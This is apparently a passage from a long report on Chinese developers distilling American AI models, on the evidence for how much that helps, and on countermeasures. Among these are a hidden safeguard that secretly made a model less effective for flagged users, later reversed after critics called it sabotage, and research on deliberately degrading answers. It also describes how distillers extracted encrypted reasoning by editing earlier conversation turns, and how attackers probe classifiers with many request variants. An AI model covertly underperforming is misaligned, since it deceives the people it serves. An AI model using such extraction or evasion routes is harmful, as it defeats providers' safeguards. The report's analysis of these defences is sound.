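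Moonshot's fullest denial came from Huang Zhenxin, who heads its business with companies. The journalist 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reports that Huang rejected the suggestion that K3 is a distilled copy of an existing model and credited original work on its architecture. The company describes several changes:

- A new form of attention copes with very long tasks at less cost. Huang said that making the text a model can handle ten times longer raises the training cost only tenfold, whereas the cost of ordinary attention grows faster than the length.
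- A method called attention residuals changes how the layers of the network pass information to one another. Huang said that it makes the model 25% more efficient to run.
- A new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, supposedly gets as much from 20 trillion tokens of data as an ordinary one gets from 40 trillion.
- The model is divided into 896 "experts", of which only 16 work on any given token, so it doesn't need all its weights at once.

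Moonshot says its structural changes together make its model about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. These are the company's own figures, but the changes are the kind of work that distillation can't replace, because a teacher's answers contain no information about how to design attention or an optimiser. If Moonshot took 85 billion tokens from Claude, the higher estimate for the exchanges disclosed in February, that would be about 0.4% of a training run of 20 trillion tokens, the figure Huang gave. A small share can matter a lot in post-training, so the percentage isn't conclusive, but "core" is an odd description of it without evidence of an outsized effect.

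Huang rejected the idea that K3 is a copy, which is not the same as saying that Moonshot never trained on an American model's outputs. A developer can invent a new optimiser and also fine-tune on Claude's answers.

Some people with no reason to favour Moonshot also doubt that distillation explains K3. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked the release for weakening the returns on frontier models but conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance, according to 李. Anastasios Angelopoulos runs Arena, a site where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. K3 reached the top of Arena's leaderboard for building web pages, ahead of Fable 5, and Angelopoulos told The Information that this challenged the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. K3 beat Fable 5 on one kind of task, which a model that only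 imitated Fable 5 should have trouble doing. Reinforcement learning can take a model past the examples it started from.

Part of K3's apparent strength may come from how Moonshot tested it, rather than from distillation or architecture. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Moonshot ran all its tests at maximum effort, which typically used many more tokens than Fable did in similar tests. He thinks K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use. He also calls the model "somewhat distilled" and thinks it is closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training. One would expect this pattern if Claude's answers had helped, since they are most useful in post-training, but a company short of chips and good at reinforcement learning might also produce it.

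The government could strengthen its case by publishing its evidence. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers complained about the lack of it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on July 21 that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, according to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026). A watermark in this sense is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider puts into its model's text, and a student model trained on enough of that text may reproduce the pattern. If Bessent meant this literally, the watermarks would be better evidence than access logs, because they would show that the American models' answers had got into the training data. They still wouldn't show how much those answers improved the Chinese model, and investigators would have to rule out that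 the developer had collected the marked text from the public web.

### What Chinese documents show

Chinese researchers have written openly about training on American models' answers. In November 2026, Reuters published the results of its review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes how the practice spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use.

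In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. In April 2025 Alibaba's own researchers described a more systematic process. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models on it. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on a programming problem, and trained a smaller model to write such plans.

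A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a Chinese team can put a difficult question to an expensive American model once, then reuse the answer in training as often as it likes. This is very valuable to a developer short of computing power.

The Reuters review is good evidence that the practice is common and that companies have software to automate the collection and specialist staff to prepare the data. It is much weaker evidence about frontier models, because the student models in these examples are small or medium-sized and GPT-4o, the teacher in the Meituan paper, was nearly two years old by February 2026. Reuters searched for documents about distillation, so the 300 it found can't show what share of Chinese AI research relies on it. The Shanghai researchers warned that depending too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers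 waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

Chinese official documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but they don't instruct anyone to distil American models. When US Commerce Department officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitment.

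In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Sunny Cheung draws a stronger conclusion from similar material. After reading Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026, he concluded that distillation has become "essential to the rise" of Chinese models. He found a deliberate effort to capture step-by-step reasoning, the most expensive ability to build and the one where American laboratories lead most clearly. The papers are good evidence of intention, since researchers who publish a method for extracting reasoning presumably think it useful. But "essential" means that the models would not have risen without distillation, and no paper about one method can establish that.

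People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. A US official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its answer, and neither estimated how much of the progress came from distillation.

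### When the gap narrowed

If distillation were the main reason for China's progress, one might expect the gap to have narrowed when distillation was heaviest. A rough check is possible using figures that the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, published with its October 2026 report "Minding the Gap".

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* compares American and Chinese models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score based on results from more than 50 benchmarks. The best American model was about 26 points ahead of the best Chinese one in September 2023. By January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, the lead had shrunk to about 3 points, 142 to 139. It had grown to about 9 points by November 2025. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored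 158, a lead of 5 points. SCSP read the values up to November 2025 off a chart, so they may be off by a point or so.

This fits poorly with the agencies' account, because the gap narrowed mostly before or around late 2024, when the first campaigns they describe began. It then widened during 2025, even though the agencies say Moonshot's campaign began in the middle of that year and those of Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun in its last months.

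But the timing doesn't refute them either. In 2023 Chinese developers were far behind, and the first steps in catching up are usually the easiest. They may have distilled American models for years before anyone measured it. Answers collected in late 2025 would show up in models released in 2026, when the gap did narrow again. The gap also depends on American progress, which came in jumps. SCSP, which favours a tougher policy on distillation, acknowledges that "Convergence does not establish causation." It accepts that Chinese engineers have made real gains and that benchmark scores can't separate those gains from the effect of distillation.

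By the same figures, the American frontier rose from 142 in January 2025 to Fable's 163 in June 2026, or about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, K3's deficit of 5 points amounts to roughly four months. Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind the best closed models and guessed six. In the spring, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind, but it used different tests, so the gap hasn't necessarily halved since then. Mowshowitz thinks the gap has shrunk, but adds that models now improve more in a month than they used to, so a six-month lag is a larger difference in capability than it once was.

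SCSP also counts more than 44.8 million exchanges that Anthropic has attributed to Chinese developers, made through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba's operators account for most of the exchanges. SCSP warns that these numbers come from Anthropic and that nobody has independently verified them. The numbers measure how hard the developers tried to get Claude's answers, which is some indication of how much they valued those answers.

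### The case for "supplement"

The agencies write that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns "indicate that distillation is not a supplement" to the companies' work. The effort does suggest that distillation helps, since companies don't usually maintain thousands of accounts, and replace them as they are banned, for something that makes no difference. But companies also go to a lot of trouble for moderate advantages, particularly cheap ones. A developer that can save two months for a few million dollars will do so, even if it could have reached the same capabilities without help.

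Sokhansanj draws the opposite conclusion from DeepSeek's case. Anthropic recorded far fewer exchanges by DeepSeek than by Moonshot or MiniMax, yet DeepSeek's models are among the most powerful in China. To Sokhansanj, this suggests that DeepSeek may have done no more than what Musk said AI companies generally do. If the number of exchanges determined a model's quality, MiniMax, with almost 90 times as many as DeepSeek, should have had much better models.

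The comparison is suggestive, but it counts only the traffic that one provider detected, and the agencies say that DeepSeek also used GPT, Gemini and Grok. Even with perfect counts, comparing companies would be misleading, because weaker companies have more reason to distil. Similarly, the patients who take the most medicine are often the sickest, but that doesn't mean the medicine failed.

The better argument for "supplement" comes from the methods the developers have published, because other developers can test a published method but not a press statement. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, told the House Select Committee on China in April 2026 that the distillation campaigns were serious but did not fully explain Chinese progress. He said that Chinese laboratories had described genuine innovations in papers and technical reports, and that American researchers recognised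 them as such.

Fedasiuk wants sanctions on developers that obtain answers by fraud, but he agrees with the sceptics that Chinese models do not depend on distillation. In his account, R1's efficiency came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, and Moonshot's work in early 2026 on swarms of cooperating agents was its own. He writes that distillation helps Chinese laboratories get reasoning started in their models, but that stopping it "will slow, not stop, Chinese progress".

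Lambert argues that imitating a frontier model's answers is probably most useful when a developer moves into a new field, such as advanced physics problems on which American laboratories are far ahead. The developer gets a first set of worked examples that its own model could not have produced, and can then build on them. If so, distillation may contribute a lot to one ability and almost nothing to another, and a single word such as "core" or "supplement" can't describe its role across all of one model's abilities, let alone across the models of six companies.

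The public evidence strongly supports the agencies' claim that the six companies sought answers from American models persistently and on a large scale, but only weakly supports their claim that the companies' own models depend on those answers. That evidence better supports calling the answers a supplement of unknown size.

### The experiment that would measure it

The size is unknown because everyone observes each model only once. K3 exists as Moonshot trained it. Nobody outside the company has seen the K3 that it would have trained without Claude's answers, and the effect of distillation is the difference between the two:

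$$\Delta = S(B,\, O + T) - S(B,\, O + R)$$

$S$ is the score of the finished model on some test. $B$ is the model before post-training, $O$ is the developer's own data, $T$ is the data from the American teacher, and $R$ is whatever the developer would have used instead of $T$. Everything else, including the computing power and the reinforcement learning, has to be the same in both runs. Each run needs repeating, because two runs on the same data in a different random order give slightly different scores.

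K3 scored 158. If Moonshot did use Claude's answers and K3 would have scored 157 without them, distillation added less than a month of progress at the American frontier's recent pace. If K3 would have scored 145, distillation added more than ten months. Anthropic's logs, the release dates, the Chinese papers and K3's place on the leaderboards would look the same in both cases, so more evidence of the same kind, such as another ten million exchanges, wouldn't settle how much distillation contributed. Just Security adds that the gain probably varies with the ability in question, the model's design and the developer's skill in using the data, so an experiment to measure it would give a different result for each developer.

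The experiments by Jiang and by Mansurov and colleagues had this form, but their models were tiny compared with K3. A good teacher model greatly improves models that small, whereas a developer near the frontier can already generate examples with its own strong models.

The choice of $R$ matters because a second run that only leaves out the teacher's data will exaggerate the effect. A competent developer would replace that data with answers from its own earlier models, as DeepSeek did for most of R1's fine-tuning data, or pay experts to write them, or take them from an open-weight model. Using the best legal alternative in the second run measures what a developer would lose if American companies shut it out completely, which is the figure that matters for policy. A second pair of runs would have to test the effect of grading by giving the student a different grader during reinforcement learning.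 The experimenters should also record how much extra time and computing power the student needs to reach the same score without the teacher, because losing the teacher may delay a developer by months rather than lower its model's score.

Moonshot is best placed to do all this and may already have done so, since developers routinely train a model with and without a set of data to see whether it helps. But it has no reason to publish the result. If Anthropic has kept the exchanges it attributes to Moonshot, it could try to approximate the result by training one of the older Kimi models, whose weights are public, with and without those exchanges. Anthropic would have to guess the rest of Moonshot's training recipe, and it would have an interest in finding a large effect.

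An independent body would be more credible. Sokhansanj proposes CAISI, though it is part of the Commerce Department and so not entirely disinterested. He would have it study whether distillation improves dangerous abilities, whether it passes on or strips away safeguards, which kinds of access matter most, and whether distilling from open-weight models, which anyone can download, would work equally well. The answer to the last question will change as those models improve. Developers can now use K3's weights to generate millions of worked solutions without sending a single request to an American company, and the better such models become, the less developers lose when Anthropic closes their accounts.

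## Anthropic's product changes against distillation

Anthropic repeatedly changed its products during 2026 to make copying harder, without waiting for anyone to measure how much distillation helps its competitors. Each change also affected honest customers.

In February, Anthropic described how it detects distillation. It uses classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories, to look for requests typical of distillation, including those meant to draw out step-by-step reasoning. It uses behavioural fingerprinting to look for signs of distillation in how customers use the API, and other tools to search for coordination among large numbers of accounts. Anthropic combined these with its stricter checks on educational, security-research and start-up accounts, and was developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers.

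To compare requests, a provider has to keep them for a while. Some business customers had arranged for nobody to store their requests or Claude's answers. From June 9, Anthropic required most of these customers to accept 30 days' storage to use its most capable models, including through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Its examples are espionage and extortion, but the same is true of distillation. Data from Amazon's cloud stays with Amazon, however, so storing it doesn't by itself let Anthropic search it.

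### Visible and hidden safeguards on Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on the day the storage rule took effect. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but comes with more safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and work that could accelerate frontier AI development.

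If the distillation classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the app told the user. In the API, Anthropic blocked flagged requests by default and gave a reason, but developers could choose to have Opus 4.8 answer them. Substituting Opus 4.8 protected only Fable 5's newest abilities. Opus 4.8 was itself worth copying, and the American security agencies later named it among the models that Z.ai had distilled. Anthropic also labelled the substitute answers, so a distiller could easily separate them from Fable 5's.

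Initially, Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with frontier development tasks, such as building pre-training systems or designing AI chips, but Anthropic would reduce its effectiveness without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage from the system card. Anthropic could change the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal computation as it wrote, or fine-tune a small number of its weights. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

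Distillers want answers to train on and may ask about anything, unlike people who ask Claude how to design a chip because they want engineering advice. Anthropic announced from the start that it would tell users when it rerouted a request, including for suspected distillation. The hidden safeguard kept requests with Fable 5 but made it less effective. Some press reports confused the two safeguards. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable 5 would "quietly reroute requests to a lesser model".

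The hidden safeguard drew protests within hours. Goldman (2026) quotes several critics in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert objected to losing full access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it supported the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research.

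Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and apologised. Its developer team said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and cause few false alarms, so Anthropic could release the model sooner. The team called this "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the team's statement. Anthropic revised the system card on June 11, and flagged requests about frontier development now fall back visibly to Opus. The company warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

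The visible safeguards had already caused complaints. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, found them "a little too trigger-happy". Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that it had put the classifiers' coverage ahead of their precision to release Fable 5 sooner. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. That figure counts fallbacks on every subject and doesn't show how many were mistakes.

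### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

Even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people if the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 95 of those 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 legitimate accounts. These numbers are invented, because Anthropic has not published error rates for its distillation classifiers.

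| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other customers | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All accounts | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The share of flagged accounts that are innocent is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 99{,}900}{0.01 \times 99{,}900 + 0.95 \times 100} = \frac{999}{1{,}094} \approx 91\%$$

If the provider responds visibly, the 999 innocent customers find out that something is wrong. They can reword the request, use another model or complain, and their complaints help the provider correct the detector. The 95 distillers also find out, and can try different wordings or accounts until the detector misses them.

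If the provider secretly gives worse answers, distillers may waste money on poor training data. But the provider also deceives more than ten honest customers for every distiller, and those customers may spend days looking for the cause of a bad result. They don't know they were wrongly flagged, so they can't report the mistake, and the detector is less likely to improve.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) opposes the policy but gives the best case for secrecy. Automated attackers often try many versions of a request and learn from which ones the safeguard flags. They learn much less from an answer that is only slightly worse than usual. But it also questions why, if secrecy works better, Anthropic didn't use it against hacking, where the danger is greater. Anthropic gave haste as its reason, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because it had to release all these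 safeguards on the same day.

Secrecy can also harm customers whose accounts the detector doesn't flag. The author's friends in AI safety research couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the hidden safeguard, so they were very reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. In the example, the 98,901 honest customers who aren't flagged would have no way of knowing that they weren't.

If the detector wrongly flagged only one honest account in a thousand, about half the flagged accounts would belong to distillers. Adding a second check to the original detector can achieve more. If the second check used unrelated evidence, such as shared payment cards, and confirmed 90% of the distillers but only 1% of the innocent accounts, about 86 distillers and 10 innocent customers would remain flagged. In practice, the two checks will often make the same mistakes. For example, both may flag a company that sends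 one template through many accounts.

With error rates like those in the first example, a visible response is clearly better, particularly when a user flagged by mistake still gets an answer from Opus 4.8. Secret measures would be easier to justify when several kinds of evidence had already tied an account to a distillation campaign. The American security agencies recommended something similar in September, advising companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The harm to innocent customers would depend on how much evidence a company required before treating an account as suspect.

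A mistake can also affect many people if the account belongs to a company with its own customers. Since October 20, businesses that resell Claude or build it into their products have been able to tell Anthropic which of their customers sent each request. Anthropic can then restrict that customer instead of the whole business, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). This helps honest resellers, but a transfer station has little reason to identify its customers truthfully.

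### How companies conceal reasoning

Reasoning traces are among the most valuable things a distiller can collect, so Anthropic conceals Claude's. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw reasoning. Customers can get a summary written by a different model. On newer Claude models, they see the summary only if they request it, but they pay for all the reasoning tokens either way.

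Claude still needs its reasoning as a task continues. For example, Claude might think about a software fault and then ask the customer's program to run a test. When the result comes back, Claude needs the reasoning that led to the test. The API therefore encrypts the full reasoning and sends it to the customer in a "thinking block". The customer's program can't read the block but returns it with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it for Claude.

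OpenAI and Google use much the same arrangement as Anthropic. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) explains that all three companies send the full reasoning in encrypted form and either hide the readable part or reduce it to a summary. This way, they don't have to store every customer's reasoning on their own servers. But the researchers recovered hidden reasoning from models of all three companies.

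Anthropic also refuses requests for Claude to write out its reasoning as part of its answer. Harmless software can trigger this safeguard. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives examples such as a prompt that tells the model to fill in a scratchpad before answering, or a form with a field called "reasoning". Anthropic recommends no substitute model for these requests and instead tells developers to reword them. Developers can still ask for a short explanation of an answer or the evidence for it.

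Since September 24, Anthropic has charged customers for these refusals even when Claude produces no output. Anthropic says charging for them disrupts large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, a million refused requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $10,000. That might deter a small reseller but is unlikely to deter a large AI developer.

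Anthropic charges only for kinds of refusal where it measures "low volumes of false positives". Even with a low volume, most of the refusals could be wrong. In the example above, the detector wrongly flags only 1% of honest accounts, yet 91% of the accounts it flags are honest. Honest customers might each pay for only a few refusals, but Anthropic hasn't published the figures needed to tell what share of the charges they pay.

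### Preserved thinking

At the end of August, Anthropic began to restrict what customers could do with the encrypted reasoning, under rules it calls "preserved thinking". The rules matter because a customer's program normally resends the whole conversation with each request, and could previously change the earlier parts.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a support article, says that distillers commonly exploited this freedom. By changing the conversation before a thinking block, they could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. The API now checks for such changes:

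1. The customer's program sends its instructions, a list of the tools Claude may use, and a question. It receives an answer and a thinking block.
2. For the next question, it sends all of this back and adds the new question at the end.
3. The API checks that the instructions, tools and messages before the thinking block are the same as when Claude produced it.
4. If they are, Claude can use its earlier reasoning. If they are not, the API returns an error. Developers can choose to have it remove the block instead, in which case Claude answers without that reasoning.

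Suppose a travel agency's program asks Claude to plan a train journey to Lyon. The program can then ask about hotels, because that only adds to the conversation, but it can't change "Lyon" to "Nice" in its first request while keeping Claude's reasoning about Lyon.

Anthropic also restricts which models can use a block of reasoning. Opus 5.5 can't use Fable 5.1's reasoning, for example, although Fable 5.1 can use Opus 5.5's. If a customer switches from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, the API leaves out the reasoning and Opus 5.5 works from the visible conversation.

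On some models, a block works only in the account that produced it or in a linked account, such as another in the same company. If a distiller collects thousands of conversations and Anthropic then bans the account, a new account can't use the reasoning in those conversations. Resellers therefore benefit less from quickly replacing banned accounts, as the networks Anthropic described in February did. Anthropic's technical guide *Preserved thinking* adds that on several models the company can ignore reasoning from another account that is no longer in good standing.

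The account rule also protects privacy. Developers often publish records of their work with Claude and other models without knowing what the encrypted thinking blocks contain. Panfilov and colleagues found 182 passwords, keys and other credentials hidden in the reasoning in published records. A developer who had removed a password from the readable text could still have published it in a thinking block.

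Anthropic introduced the rules gradually, beginning with API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026:

| Model | Released | Accounts that can't change earlier turns | Reasoning tied to the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | New accounts | No |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | New accounts | No |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | New accounts | Yes |
| Haiku 5.5 | October 7 | New accounts | Yes |
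| Fable 5.2 | November 9 | All accounts | Yes |

Anthropic says it started with new accounts because distillation was most concentrated there. This meant most existing customers did not have to change their software immediately. But it also made older accounts more valuable to distillers, and the Chinese resale market already had suppliers who dealt in accounts. Older accounts can no longer change earlier turns on Fable 5.2, the newest model, but they still can on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

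Unlike the classifiers, preserved thinking doesn't require Anthropic to decide who is a distiller. The API applies the same test to every account the rule covers, so nobody comes under suspicion by mistake. The rule also covers accounts on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, where Anthropic may see little of what customers do. The drawback is that the rule affects every honest developer whose software changes earlier turns.

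### What honest developers pay

Anthropic accepts that there are good reasons to change an earlier part of a conversation. The most common is probably compaction, in which a program replaces the oldest messages with a summary to keep a long task within the amount of text the model can handle. Other programs insert reminders or change which tools Claude can use, for example by removing access to a database once Claude has finished with it.

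Developers who do these things have to rewrite part of their software or let the API remove the reasoning. Removing the reasoning keeps the program running, but Claude may have to repeat it. Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of tokens Claude writes, which the customer pays for, and recommends removal only as a temporary fix.

Deleting confidential information has also become more disruptive. If a customer pastes a password into a conversation and the developer later deletes it, Anthropic tells the developer to also remove every thinking block after the password first appeared. This is sensible because the reasoning may repeat the password. But if the password appeared early in a long task, Claude loses most of its reasoning.

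Anthropic has built replacements for the most common changes. Developers can add or remove tools without rewriting earlier messages. Since September 14, two weeks after the restrictions began, the API can also summarise old messages itself while keeping the latest ones word for word, though this feature is still a trial version. Developers with older accounts can check which of their requests would fail before they turn the rule on.

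Services that pass requests to Claude on behalf of other software face a further difficulty because the rule may apply to one provider's accounts but not another's. OpenRouter, which connects customers to many providers, advises developers to only add to a conversation, because changes to earlier turns may be rejected. It passes on Anthropic's error message and doesn't remove the thinking blocks for developers.

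Developers save money by leaving earlier turns unchanged, because the API can reuse its work on text it has already processed and Anthropic charges less for that text. On Fable 5.1, it costs $0.25 per million tokens instead of $10. Software that constantly changes old messages gets less of this discount, so some developers might have stopped changing them even without the rule. It is unknown how many developers had to rewrite their software because of the rule, or how much that cost them.

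### Whether the measures reduced copying

Anthropic's descriptions of these changes contain no figures on how much copying they prevented. The best outside evidence concerns concealed reasoning. Willison (2026) noted on August 11, in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, that Panfilov and colleagues had reported their findings to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and could no longer carry out the same attacks afterwards. So the companies can block a known attack quickly. But preserved thinking began on August 31, so it can't have stopped the researchers. Their test also doesn't show whether distillers had other methods or collected less.

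The measures announced in February didn't end large campaigns. Anthropic later attributed 28.8 million exchanges, about 640,000 a day, to Alibaba's operators, far more than the total in its February report. Part of the increase may come from better detection rather than more copying. Copying might also have increased more without the measures.

Fable 5's safeguards were also imperfect. Six days after the model's release, lordx64 published a small model labelled as trained on Fable 5's answers. The label could be wrong, and collecting a small number of answers would be hard to detect. But if the American security agencies are right that Moonshot used Fable 5 for Kimi K3, the distillation classifier missed a great deal of distillation in its first five weeks.

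The effect of preserved thinking is even harder to judge. The security agencies published their accusations only eight days after it began, and the campaigns for which they gave dates had started by the middle of the year. The survival of the resale market is not good evidence either, because many buyers want help with programming and do not need Claude's hidden reasoning.

Even if preserved thinking works perfectly, it protects only the reasoning that Anthropic conceals. A distiller can still train on Claude's visible answers, or use Claude to clean data and grade another model's work, if the classifiers don't detect it. Jiang's experiment showed how much a student model gains from the working in a teacher's answers. Good answers to mathematics problems often include this working so that customers can follow the solution, and Anthropic can't remove it without making Claude less useful to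 them.

Anthropic could check whether copying has fallen by applying the same detector to its traffic before and after each change, so that improvements in detection didn't distort the comparison. It could also look for watermarks in competitors' models, as Bessent said the government had done. Anthropic has watermarked Fable 5.1's text since the model's release in September, and presents the watermark as a way to identify AI-generated text. If the watermark showed up strongly in a Chinese model released next year, it would be good evidence that distillers were still getting past Anthropic's defences.

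## Experiments with answers that teach a copier less

Hiding Claude's reasoning doesn't protect the answers that customers see. Since 2025, researchers have tried to alter those answers so that a student model trained on them learns less, while honest users lose little. The American security agencies later recommended doing this.

An experiment on such a defence has to report two quantities: how useful the altered answers are to the user, and how accurate a student becomes after training on them. Researchers usually measure usefulness as the share of test questions that the altered answers get right. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, express the goal as two conditions:

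$$A(S) - A(S') > \delta \qquad\qquad A(T) - A(T') \le \epsilon$$

$A$ is accuracy on a test. $T$ is the ordinary teacher and $T'$ is the teacher with altered answers. $S$ and $S'$ are students trained on the answers of $T$ and $T'$ respectively. Altering the answers should lower the student's accuracy by more than a large margin $\delta$, and the teacher's by no more than a small margin $\epsilon$.

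Knowing how accurate the student was before it saw any of the teacher's answers also helps in measuring a defence's effect. Suppose it scored 30% at first, 50% after ordinary distillation and 20% after training on altered answers. A developer who sees the score fall will discard the altered answers and go back to 30%, so the copier loses 20 points plus the cost of collecting useless data, rather than the 30 points between the two trained students.

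### Changing how the model picks its tokens

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, intervene each time the teacher chooses a token. The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. For every token that could come next, it estimates whether training on that token would make the stand-in better or worse at a task such as mathematics. It then makes the helpful tokens less likely and the harmful ones more likely:

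$$p'(v) = \frac{1}{N}\exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(v)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(v)\right)$$

$$\hat\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p_P(v;\,\theta_P + \varepsilon g) - \log p_P(v;\,\theta_P)}{\varepsilon}$$

In the first formula, $p_T(v)$ is the probability that the teacher gives token $v$ after the text so far, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $N$ makes the new probabilities add up to one. $\hat\Delta(v)$ is the estimated harm to the stand-in from training on $v$, and $\lambda$ sets how much that harm counts. With $\lambda = 0$, the teacher writes normally. In the second formula, $p_P$ is the stand-in's probability and $\theta_P$ are its weights. The direction $g$ is the change to those weights that increases the stand-in's error on the task fastest, and $\varepsilon$ is a very small step.

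Calculating the harm directly would mean training the stand-in on each token in the vocabulary and retesting it each time. Savani and his co-authors avoid this by using a symmetry. For very small steps, how much learning a token raises the stand-in's error is proportional to how much raising that error makes the token more likely. The provider can prepare one slightly worse copy of the stand-in in advance. If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, learning that token would do harm. This takes two runs of the stand-in for each token the teacher generates.

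In the earlier example, the teacher gave "cup", "mug" and "glass" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If $\lambda\hat\Delta$ were −0.5, 0 and 1 for the three words and the temperature were 1, the new probabilities would be about 0.47, 0.22 and 0.30. "Cup" would still be the most likely word, but "glass" would come up about three times as often as before.

The teacher was a model with 7 billion weights that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and the student was a Llama model with 3 billion. The stand-in was a Qwen model, which is from a different family than the student. The models were tested on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, which has harder competition problems. Savani and colleagues compared their method with raising the temperature, which makes all answers more random. Antidistillation sampling pushed the student below its original accuracy while the teacher was still at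 70%, whereas raising the temperature did so only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

Accuracy overstates how useful those answers were, though, because the test can count an answer as a success when a paying customer might not. In one published example, from a setting where the teacher scored 71%, its reasoning about a painter's sales began with the word "fiber" over and over, followed by an apology that it was "not designed to help with painting charges", before it solved the problem correctly.

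Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, build the defence into the model instead, so that it needs no second model while writing. The name stands for defensive output generation. They retrain only the teacher's last layer, which turns its internal state into scores for the tokens, to lower this loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\sum_t m_t\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_T \,\|\, p_P\right)_t$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the answers right. KL measures how far the teacher's probabilities at position $t$ are from those of a small stand-in model, and the minus sign rewards the teacher for increasing that distance. The switch $m_t$ is 1 in the reasoning and 0 in the final answer, so this reward applies only to the reasoning.

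After 100 steps of this training on GSM8K, a teacher of the same kind as in Savani's experiment scored 1.5 points higher on that test and 2.4 points lower on a test of school science. A Gemma student with a billion weights scored 22.7 points lower than the comparison student on GSM8K and 39 points lower on common-sense questions, which the defensive training had not covered. But Li and colleagues describe the comparison student once as a student of the undefended teacher and once as the untouched original. If it was the original, the results show that the altered answers made the student worse, but not whether ordinary answers would have improved it. The defence is also sensitive to $\lambda$, and when they made it about three times as large as their usual setting, the scores of both teacher and student fell to nearly zero.

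### Rewriting the reasoning, the probabilities or the style

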